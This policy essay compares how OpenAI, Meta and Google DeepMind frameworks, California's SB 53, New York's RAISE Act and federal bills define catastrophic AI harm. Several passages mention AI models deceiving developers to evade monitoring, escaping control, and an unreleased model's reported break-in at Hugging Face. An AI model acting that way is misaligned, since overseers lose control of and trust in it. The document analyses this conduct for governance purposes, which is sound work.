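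The severity criterion excludes most of what goes wrong in ordinary use of AI, such as a wrongly refused loan or a missed tumour. It also limits which interests count, because deaths, injuries and dollars measure some losses poorly. For example, a government might steal an election without killing anyone or doing much damage to the economy.

The "net new" criterion excludes outcomes that people could already achieve. It is a but-for test with a fixed baseline. Anthropic's policy uses a similar baseline, a world with only 2023's models. OpenAI's test is easier to meet than it looks, because an outcome can count as net new if it couldn't previously be achieved at the same cost. In 2021 a government could spread propaganda through thousands of fake social media accounts if it hired enough writers. If one person can now do the same for a few hundred dollars, the outcome is net new.

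The last criterion excludes only harms that are both slow and repairable. A week-long blackout meets it because people feel the effects at once, and a slow harm meets it if nobody can undo the damage.

In the hiring example, levels A, B and C fail the severity criterion, whether one employer rejects the applicant or every employer does. Level D, the change across the whole market, might be large enough to meet it. If four million people lost entry-level jobs paying $50,000 a year, they would lose $200 billion in wages in one year. OpenAI doesn't specify whether "economic damage" means gross losses or losses net of gains to employers and customers. Level D would probably still fail the measurability criterion, because capability tests predict job losses poorly, which is also a problem under the EU's Code.

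OpenAI applies the criteria more flexibly to AI self-improvement than to persuasion. It tracks self-improvement, although faster AI research does not in itself injure anyone. OpenAI justified this by calling self-improvement a "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk" whose harmful consequences could be hard to predict. The decision is sensible, but if nobody can predict the consequences, nobody can say what harm the causal pathway leads to.

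### Meta's causal test

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's policy partly inspired the criteria. Two months earlier, Meta (2025) had published four criteria in its Frontier AI Framework: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI copied the last two almost word for word. It replaced "catastrophic", for which Meta gave no figures, with its own definition of severe harm.

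Only OpenAI made measurability a separate criterion. Meta had included part of the idea under plausibility, by requiring at least one "simulatable" threat scenario, meaning a sequence of events that testers can act out.

Meta's policy also contained a demanding causal test, under which Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. Suppose a model cuts the time a criminal group needs for a cyberattack from two years to a month. If the group would otherwise have given up, the model is a but-for cause of the attack. But it arguably doesn't uniquely enable the attack, because the group could have carried it out more slowly without the model. Meta covered such cases with a lower threshold, under which it would not release a model that gave "significant uplift" until it had reduced the risk.

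Meta defended the test by arguing that each threat scenario describes an essential part of the path to a catastrophe. If a model does not uniquely enable that part, Meta reasoned, the part is still a barrier and the model cannot be used to cause the catastrophe. This doesn't follow, because attackers may already have another way to complete that part. It would then not be a barrier, and the model could help them with the rest.

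In April 2026 Meta largely replaced the "uniquely enable" test in the second version of its policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Under this version, Meta mainly assesses whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which it defines as being "a material factor in a given outcome". This is effectively the material contribution test. Part of the highest threshold still uses "uniquely enable", which Meta defines as being "an essential controlling factor".

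Meta also fixed its baseline. In 2025 it had compared each outcome with what was possible using "existing tools and resources", which could include AI models already on the market. Meta could therefore have dropped a danger from its list as soon as any company released a model that posed it. The new version adds "without access to general-purpose AI", much as OpenAI had done a year earlier.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed less in practice than in name. "Stop development" became "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The new labels sound milder, but the 2025 version also let Meta continue once it had reduced the risk to a moderate level.

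### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The 2023 framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated each from low to critical and, as Fortune (2025) noted, had promised not to release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". A high enough persuasion rating could therefore have blocked a release by itself. When OpenAI rated GPT-4o in 2024, persuasion was the only category in which the model scored above low.

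OpenAI wrote that it removed persuasion because many of the challenges of AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and because persuasion did not fit the criteria for inclusion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead deal with the risk through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. OpenAI also pointed to its support for technical standards and state laws that help people tell where online content came from.

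OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion failed. The pathway is plausible enough, since a hostile government could use a model to write thousands of tailored messages before an election. The low cost of writing them would make the outcome net new. A change of government also takes effect quickly, and voters may have to wait years to reverse it.

Measurability is a more likely obstacle. Experiments can show how far a conversation with a model shifts people's opinions, but a shift of a few points doesn't show whether a real campaign would cause severe harm. However, OpenAI had been publishing persuasion ratings, so it could measure persuasion to some extent.

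OpenAI seems to have removed persuasion because of the severity criterion, since it mentioned its "specific definition of severe harms" when it rejected persuasion. If so, the exclusion depends on which interests OpenAI counts. A manipulated election is a serious loss to the people who live under the result, but it needn't involve thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

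The definition doesn't justify excluding the most extreme form of persuasion. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, recalls that the 2023 Critical threshold referred to content that could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief that goes against their natural interest. Anyone able to produce such content could persuade engineers to disable a power grid or laboratory staff to hand over a pathogen. The harm could easily be severe by OpenAI's own definition. No model was near that level in 2025, but thresholds are meant to prepare for capabilities that don't exist yet.

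Mowshowitz also rejected the argument about societal solutions, saying that even if society has to respond to AI persuasion, that "does not get OpenAI off the hook". OpenAI's treatment of biological weapons supports his view. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in biology, the framework requires OpenAI both to halt development and to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. OpenAI could have combined public measures with a threshold for persuasion in the same way.

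Mowshowitz asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, to assess the company's reasoning. It answered that the reasoning was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended making persuasion at least a Research Category. A chatbot's opinion isn't much evidence, but the suggestion was a good one. The Research Categories are for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm and need better tests, and persuasion would have fitted well alongside the five that OpenAI included.

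A small part of persuasion remained. One of the Research Categories, long-range autonomy, covers models that can carry out a long plan without human direction, and OpenAI's definition includes successful "social engineering attacks", which means tricking people into giving up access or information. The framework therefore still covers a model that talks an employee into revealing a password, but not one that talks a million voters out of voting.

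Meta draws a similar line. Its 2026 policy covers large financial losses from scams but does not list political manipulation as an outcome. The scams include "pig butchering", in which a swindler befriends someone online before proposing a fake investment. They rely heavily on persuasion, and each fraud may be small, so the losses become catastrophic only in aggregate. Meta could include this harm because financial losses are easy to count and because the company can test for the abilities that swindlers currently lack.

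### Persuasion under a legal framework

Persuasion returned to OpenAI's policies on 28 May 2026, when the company published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework covers the Code's four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. Its examples of manipulation include influence operations and election interference.

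The new policy covers much smaller harms than the old one. Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If the old policy's "thousands" of deaths means at least 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least 200 billion, the new figures are 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for money. Manipulation returned because the EU's Code specifies it by name. The lower figures don't explain its return, since an influence campaign may cause neither deaths nor property losses.

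OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three risks. For weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and describes three tiers of capability. It describes no tiers for manipulation, and calls its approach "exploratory" because manipulation is such a new area of systemic risk. This explanation is strange because OpenAI published a four-level scale for persuasion in 2023.

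OpenAI also argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. There is a good case for this, because the harm comes from many uses together. One fake comment about a candidate looks like any other comment, and a laboratory test of a single model involves no campaign to detect. A company that monitors its users may notice that 500 accounts are producing variations of the same message.

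But monitoring starts only once people have access to the model. It also gives better evidence of what users wrote than of what readers came to believe, and developers can't use it to track copies of a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights therefore needs evidence before release. OpenAI could collect such evidence and also monitor use after release, as it does for biological weapons.

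The Code requires signatories to evaluate their models for each systemic risk, and the EU's AI Office will decide whether an exploratory approach is enough. OpenAI now assesses manipulation where the law requires it, but not under its own Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own safety framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale".

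Measuring "additional expected harm" allows for uncertainty in a way that requiring a traceable path does not. If a model raises the chance of a disaster that would kill 100,000 people from 1% to 3%, the additional expected harm is 2% of 100,000, or 2,000 deaths. This increase can count even though, if the disaster happens, investigators may be unable to trace it to the model and there is a one-in-three chance that it would have happened anyway.

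Google DeepMind's threshold is narrow in other ways. It covers only misuse, so it leaves out a model that distorts opinions without anyone intending it, and it applies only in contexts the company has identified as high-stakes. It also doesn't specify how large a change in beliefs counts as "substantial". Google DeepMind based the threshold on its research into how generative AI manipulates people, and said it would keep working on ways to measure the risk. It responded to the same gap in the science by setting a provisional threshold, whereas OpenAI removed the one it had.

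### When a rival is less careful

The April 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor. Another developer might release a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable protection. The risk to the public would then be higher whatever OpenAI did, and strict safeguards on its own model would achieve less. After rigorously confirming that this has happened, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for that capability if:

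- it assesses that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim

Fortune pointed out that this could allow the release of a model with "critical risk". It also reported that experts disagreed about the rewrite as a whole and that several praised OpenAI for publishing its policy voluntarily.

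The condition about overall risk is a test of marginal risk. Suppose a rival's unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a severe biological attack from 1% to 5%. Because attackers could already use that model, weaker safeguards at OpenAI might add only 0.2 percentage points, which the company could reasonably consider too small to matter. If five companies reason this way and each add 0.2 points, the total rises by one percentage point, which equals the entire risk before the rival's model appeared.

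OpenAI says it would remain more protective than the other developer "to avoid a race to the bottom". This rules out matching the least careful company but sets no fixed minimum. If outsiders could score safeguards out of ten, a company at nine with a rival at two could drop to three and still satisfy this condition. The condition about overall risk would then be the only real restraint, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

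Public acknowledgement is probably the most useful of the three conditions because outsiders can check it. However, under the framework, a rival's carelessness could also influence an ordinary release decision without any announcement. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one of the factors it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and their safeguards.

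OpenAI uses two baselines. It decides which dangers to track by imagining a world without frontier AI, so a danger still counts as new even if a rival's model already poses it. When it decides how much protection a tracked danger requires, it considers the world as it is, including rivals' models. Each choice is defensible on its own, but together they allow a danger to stay on the list while the safeguards against it become weaker.

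### Harms that build up slowly

Some researchers think the gravest dangers from AI may build up over time, without resembling an attack or an accident. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by an uncontrollable system, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, interact and gradually weaken society. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse, and an investigator who looked only at that shock would miss most of the causes.

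In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose influence over society without a sudden shock. In their account, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in more and more of these roles, institutions lose a reason to respond to human interests, and people lose the means to correct them. This could happen without any model malfunctioning or seeking power, and each replacement may be a reasonable decision by a company under competitive pressure.

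Meta accepts that its policy may leave out such dangers. In the 2026 version, it wrote that some catastrophic harms may fail the criteria because, for example, they "unfold gradually", and assigned these to other processes in the company. The word "instantaneous" by itself would seem to exclude them, but Meta's and OpenAI's criteria both add "or irremediable". Permanent disempowerment would be irremediable by definition, so its slowness alone doesn't disqualify it.

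The alternative is hard to apply in practice because slow harms usually remain reversible until near the end. An assessor who asks early on whether a harm is reversible can truthfully answer that governments could still pass laws or voters could still object. To count the harm before it becomes irreversible, the assessor would have to predict that people will not use these remedies.

Measurability is a greater obstacle. OpenAI requires capability tests that closely track the potential for harm, but disempowerment depends on how many institutions adopt AI, which tasks they give it and whether they keep people in charge. Two models with identical test scores could have very different effects if one costs much more to use. The causal pathway also involves every developer's models, so no company can find it by examining only its own. Disempowerment also may not meet the definition of severe harm,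 since people could lose control of their institutions while staying healthy and growing richer.

Meta's treatment of a related danger supports this diagnosis. Its list of emerging risks includes people gradually losing the ability to oversee AI as organisations rely on it and human skills decline. It describes this erosion across society in terms Kulveit and colleagues might have used. Meta has not set a threshold for this risk because, it says, the methods for evaluating such risks are too immature. Its explanation doesn't mention the speed of the harm.

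A measure can be an aggregate trend rather than a laboratory test. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is met either by an AI agent better than any human research scientist or by a generation of model improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The faster pace would result from many models, people and computers together, and OpenAI is willing to halt development because of it. A company could write a comparable indicator for slow harms, such as the share of important decisions in its customers' organisations that no person reviews. The indicator would be cruder than a test of biological knowledge, and someone would have to collect the data.

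### The case for a short list

Companies have a reasonable argument for leaving slow harms out. Meta wrote in 2025 that its approach let it focus on the most urgent outcomes instead of spreading its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks". OpenAI set a high bar so that the worst dangers would get attention in proportion to their size, and noted that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that OpenAI helped found, argues that only select risks warrant the special measures in these policies, because those risks have a credible pathway to extreme harm and their effects may be immediate or irreversible.

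Astra provides the strongest support for a short list. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI could decide this because the threshold describes a specific capability, which is finding unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and developing ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A threshold for "harm to public debate" would give staff much less basis for a decision. It might never be met, or the result might depend on who made the decision.

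The Astra case also shows a weakness in how OpenAI maintains the list. In April 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, but it was still using the April 2025 version when it made the announcement about Astra. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported that a rewrite was under way, and no new version seems to have appeared since. The changes OpenAI described in August concern monitoring, alignment and security, and would not alter the five criteria or restore persuasion.

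The argument for a short list is about which dangers should be able to halt development, and it is a weaker argument against studying the others in public. For its Research Categories, OpenAI has promised to develop threat models, work on better measurements and share summaries where feasible. None of this requires it to stop training a model. It could make the same promises for persuasion and for slow economic or political harms without adding them to the list of tracked dangers.

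## California's and New York's laws on catastrophic harm

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, uses the same figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places most duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. The law doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model, so its definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what a company has to write about and report.

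New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition originally differed considerably from California's but is now nearly the same.

### California's definition, phrase by phrase

In the enacted text, which a database of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to serious harm. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

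- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

"Foreseeable and material" describes how likely the harm has to be, but the law gives no figure. If a developer estimates a one in 10,000 chance each year that its model will help someone kill 100,000 people, the expected loss is ten deaths a year. The developer could call the risk immaterial because the attack is so unlikely, or material because it would be so large. The law lets developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so the developer is the first to decide whether the risk is material. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about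 the risk, but an optimistic estimate does not violate this rule if it was reasonable and made in good faith.

The words "materially contribute" express the material contribution test. This test suits cases in which a terrorist uses a model's advice, because the terrorist's own decision doesn't remove the model from the causal chain.

Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same threshold, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough to meet it. Property damage has a separate threshold, so an incident that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither.

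The definition covers harm spread over many people, but only if it comes from a single incident. If a model attacks a payment system and ten million people lose $150 each, the total loss is $1.5 billion and the incident qualifies.

The list of conduct excludes more harms than the numerical thresholds do. If a man plans a bombing with a model's help and kills 200 people with ordinary explosives, the harm falls outside the definition because the bomb is not a listed weapon and he, not the model, carried out the crime. The hiring example also falls outside it, whether one employer rejects the applicant or all of them do, because rejecting an applicant is not listed conduct and a job she never had is probably not property.

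SB 53 also excludes risks from information that anyone can find elsewhere "in a substantially similar form", as long as the other source is not a foundation model. Anthropic's 2023 policy also left rival models out of its baseline. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a model gathers 200 facts from 200 published papers and puts them in the right order. Each fact is public, but the ordered collection is arguably a new form, and working out the order may be the hardest part for a novice.

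Two further exclusions cover lawful activity of the federal government and harm from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and these incidents can involve harms much smaller than a catastrophe. If a developer loses control of a model, or someone steals its weights, the developer must report it if even one person is injured as a result. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can qualify even if nobody is hurt, as long as it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers have to report other harm only once a catastrophic risk has materialised.

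### What California changed after SB 1047

Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It covered "critical harms" that a model "caused or materially enabled", including mass casualties from weapons and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered crimes that a model committed with "limited" human oversight, and other grave harms of comparable severity.

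On its face, SB 53 has a looser causal link than SB 1047. SB 1047 referred to enabling an attack, which means making it possible, whereas under SB 53 a contribution only has to add something substantial. Nearly everything else in the definition became narrower. SB 53 doubled the financial threshold, changed "limited" human oversight to "no meaningful" oversight, and dropped the open-ended category of other grave harms. It also requires a single incident, whereas SB 1047 had expressly included a "series of cyberattacks". SB 53 does give developers a specific number of casualties, while SB 1047 never specified how many deaths made "mass casualties".

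Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it selected models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and not because of its causal wording. After the veto he convened a group of experts, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. SB 53 follows that advice, and the change of purpose probably explains its looser causal link. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state could have sued them for damages, which gave companies a strong reason to contest the wording of the causal test. A company that only has to describe a risk has less reason to object to "contribute".

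### New York's clause on other people's crimes

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with wording close to SB 1047's. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model had caused or materially enabled. The bill did not require a single incident. It did add a clause about harm that another person inflicts, which counted only if:

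- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about
- the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as a narrower liability standard than California's, and the phrase "probable consequence" is the main reason. If a developer estimates a 3% chance per year that someone will use its model in a mass poisoning, the poisoning is foreseeable, and a 3% chance of hundreds of deaths is surely material, so it would count in California. Few people would call it probable. Lawyers sometimes use "probable consequence" for anything a sensible person would guard against, and a New York court might not have required a probability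 above 50%. But the developer could have argued that the poisoning wasn't probable, and it can't use that argument under SB 53.

Under the condition about prevention, harm may not count if no known safeguard would have stopped the attacker, even though a model that nobody can make safe is more dangerous than one with a flaw its developer could fix. Article 9(3) of the EU's AI Act has a similar effect.

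Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her as writing that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its entire text with that of California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the result as a compromise that replaced much of the original bill. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

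The two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so New York's clause on other people's crimes is gone. One small difference seems to remain. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, quotes New York's definition as covering a model that evades control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". That wording is circular because an assessor has to recognise a catastrophic risk before applying the definition of one.

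The clause had protected developers from blame for crimes committed by strangers. That protection mattered while the bill prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act, like California's, mostly requires disclosure, so developers lost little from the clause's removal. The change loosened the causal link, as in California, but the harm now has to come from a single incident.

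### Three invented cases

Suppose a man kills 60 people by releasing a nerve agent in a railway station. A frontier model talked him through making it, and he could not have found the same help elsewhere. The attack counts as catastrophic harm in California, and would count in New York from January, because the nerve agent is a chemical weapon and the model gave "expert-level assistance" that went beyond what he could have looked up. Under the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it, the attack would not have been a critical harm unless at least 40 other people were seriously injured. It would probably have counted under SB 1047, if 60 deaths are mass casualties.

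Suppose that 60 people in different towns die over a year, each after following the same model's wrong advice about medicines. The number of deaths is the same, and the model's contribution may be easier to prove because the advice is in the chat logs. But neither state's current law would cover these deaths, however many there were, because they do not arise from a "single incident". Deleting that phrase would not be enough to include them, since bad medical advice isn't on the list of conduct either.

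The last case is a fraud in which AI agents built on one model run 100 separate campaigns without supervision, and each campaign takes $20 million from its victims. The total is $2 billion, twice the threshold, and theft by false pretence is on California's list. The harm is excluded only because the current laws require a "single incident", and each campaign reaches just 2% of the threshold. The RAISE Act as passed would probably have covered the fraud, unless the developer could rely on the clause about other people because somebody had started the agents. SB 1047 would probably have covered it too, since the total is four times its threshold. If swindlers supervised the agents closely, the current laws would also exclude the fraud because they require that there be no meaningful human oversight.

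The result also depends on how a court counts incidents, and SB 53 doesn't define "incident". If one person launched all 100 campaigns from one account on the same morning, a prosecutor could call them a single incident. Insurers have long fought over the same problem. After the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, the leaseholder argued that two planes meant two "occurrences" and therefore two payments of up to about $3.5 billion each. In 2004, one jury found a single occurrence under some insurers' wording, and another jury found two under other insurers' wording. New York's new AI office can issue rules to implement the RAISE Act and could use them to explain how to count linked attacks, but it could hardly interpret "single incident" to cover 60 unrelated deaths.

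### Whether a single incident is the right limit

This limit is workable because a developer can imagine a specific attack, test whether its model would help, and write down what it will do about the result. A duty to assess everything that might add up to 50 deaths would cover almost any product with enough users, so the required plan would be vague. California's legislators also wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, though the revenue and computing thresholds already prevent most of that burden.

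A better argument is that harm from a single attack is easier to prove. Investigators have a place, a date, a suspect and perhaps a record of what the suspect asked the model. With scattered deaths, they have to separate the deaths the model caused from those that would have happened anyway. Suppose a model has 500 million users, who die by suicide at roughly the world average rate of nine per 100,000 people a year. About 45,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the model had no effect. That is more than 120 a day, so a rule that counted every user's suicide would reach 50 deaths in less than half a day.

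This argument works against a crude total, but not every total. The law already requires a material contribution, and a regulator could count only the deaths in which logs or other records show one. The fraud case is even easier, because victims know what they lost and the agents' records show who took it, so a regulator could add up 100 documented thefts without using statistics.

The strongest reason to doubt the limit is that one AI model serves millions of people at once, so a single defect can harm many of them separately. A model that gives 60 people a fatally wrong dose over a year has killed as many people through one fault as a factory that fatally poisons 60 people in one afternoon. An attacker can also stay under the threshold on purpose, because six poisonings of ten people each might count as six incidents, each well below 50 people.

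Because of the threshold, developers don't have to report the first five fraud campaigns, or the first 50, so officials may not see the pattern until journalists or the police find it. California could keep the high threshold for its most demanding duties and also require a yearly count of smaller harms with a shared cause. That count would at least help the state decide whether the threshold is sensible. SB 53 instead requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier developer and frontier model each year, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

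One defence of the limit is that it restricts only the special duties and leaves ordinary law in place. The relatives of someone who died after taking a model's advice can still sue, and prosecutors can still charge fraudsters. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and each family has to prove its own case. SB 53 is meant to make developers look ahead, but it doesn't require them to look ahead for accumulated harm.

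### Federal bills

Congress could replace the state laws without changing much about which harms count. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that all the US bills it compared define catastrophic risk by high thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats most of California's definition word for word, including "materially contribute" and "a single incident", so it gives the same result in all three invented cases. It adds cyber weapons to the list and excludes "the loss of value of equity" from property. The exclusion matters if a cyberattack does $300 million of damage and the victim's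 shares then fall by $5 billion. Under California's law, someone could at least argue that the shareholders lost intangible property.

The bill also makes a less visible change to the baseline. In place of "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, it refers to assistance "that is not publicly available". If a rival has released a model that gives the same help to anyone who downloads it, that help is arguably public, and the second developer's model may fall outside the definition. The bill keeps California's exclusion for public information, which doesn't count other foundation models as public sources, and a court might read the two provisions together. As drafted, though, they are inconsistent, and the new wording could let a developer argue that another model already gives the same help, an excuse that California's baseline rules out.

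The definition would also have heavier consequences than it does in the states. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. The phrase "single incident" would therefore help determine when the government can stop a model. Officials could suspend a model that was about to help with the nerve agent attack, but they could not use this power against the fraud campaigns, although other federal laws against fraud would still apply.

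The bill would bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. States could still regulate companies that use AI, so a state could use civil rights law to act against discrimination by the employers in the hiring example.

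It is less clear whether a state could make developers track harms that build up. The ban on state transparency rules covers only catastrophic risks. Sixty scattered deaths do not count as one, so a state could perhaps require developers to publish figures on them. But the ban on state incident-reporting rules covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no minimum size. A state might therefore break federal law by requiring developers to report each death to it, even though those deaths fall outside the federal definition of catastrophic risk.

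In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had given to some congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. This "imminent enumerated risk", as the draft terms it, would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls. Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026) reports that the draft covers more models than the FRONTIER Act because its computing threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

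Blocking a model would be harder, however, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, users and the public (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override the state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

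Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the threshold was "pulled directly from existing standards in California law" but that it was probably time to re-evaluate it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the complaints that such thresholds are too high valid, and cites as an example the break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model. Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. Under SB 53, the incident would be reportable only if the model had deceived its developer in the way the law describes. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover it, because it requires developers to report any loss of control, with or without an injury.

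Lower thresholds would cover more events like that one, but little of the harm that accumulates across incidents. Each of the 60 scattered deaths is a separate incident, so even a threshold of two deaths would exclude them. To include the fraud campaigns without adding their losses together, Congress would have to lower the financial threshold from $1 billion to below $20 million.

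## Canada's impact questionnaire and New York City's hiring audit

A wrongly rejected job application falls far below the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in California's law. Two older sets of rules cover smaller harms like this. Under a directive that took effect in 2019, Canada's federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they automate decisions about people. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring tools to publish an audit for race and sex bias.

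### Environmental review as the model

Algorithmic impact assessments take their name and much of their form from environmental review. In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed that police departments write "algorithmic impact statements" before adopting software that predicts crime, as agencies write environmental statements before building a dam. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, extended the idea to all public agencies in 2018. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) names human rights assessments as another precedent and describes the early proposals as a form of self-regulation.

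Canada's version also dates from 2018. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the paper that proposed it, argued that new technology fails if the public doesn't trust it. It cited an Ipsos poll in which only 22% of Canadians found it acceptable to use algorithms in personnel decisions, and 28% found it acceptable to use AI in deciding who may immigrate.

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, studied the history of impact assessments in several fields and found that the model has an inherent difficulty because it measures harm indirectly. Assessors construct "impacts" as measures that stand in for the harms people suffer, so that an organisation can record them and answer for them. If an airport's neighbours can't sleep, for example, assessors might record the average noise level over 24 hours, which is easy to measure,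 but that average can fall while more planes land at three in the morning.

Metcalf and colleagues think algorithms are especially prone to this problem. Organisations may choose measures that make sense to their own staff but are too distant from what people experience. They propose keeping impacts as close to harms as possible and involving the people affected as well as technical experts. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, by several of the same researchers, divides an assessment into ten components and separates "impact" from "harms and redress".

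An assessor can't measure a harm that hasn't happened yet, so an assessment has to measure something at some distance from the harm. But it is reasonable to test any assessment by checking whether greater harm leads to a worse score.

### How the Canadian questionnaire works

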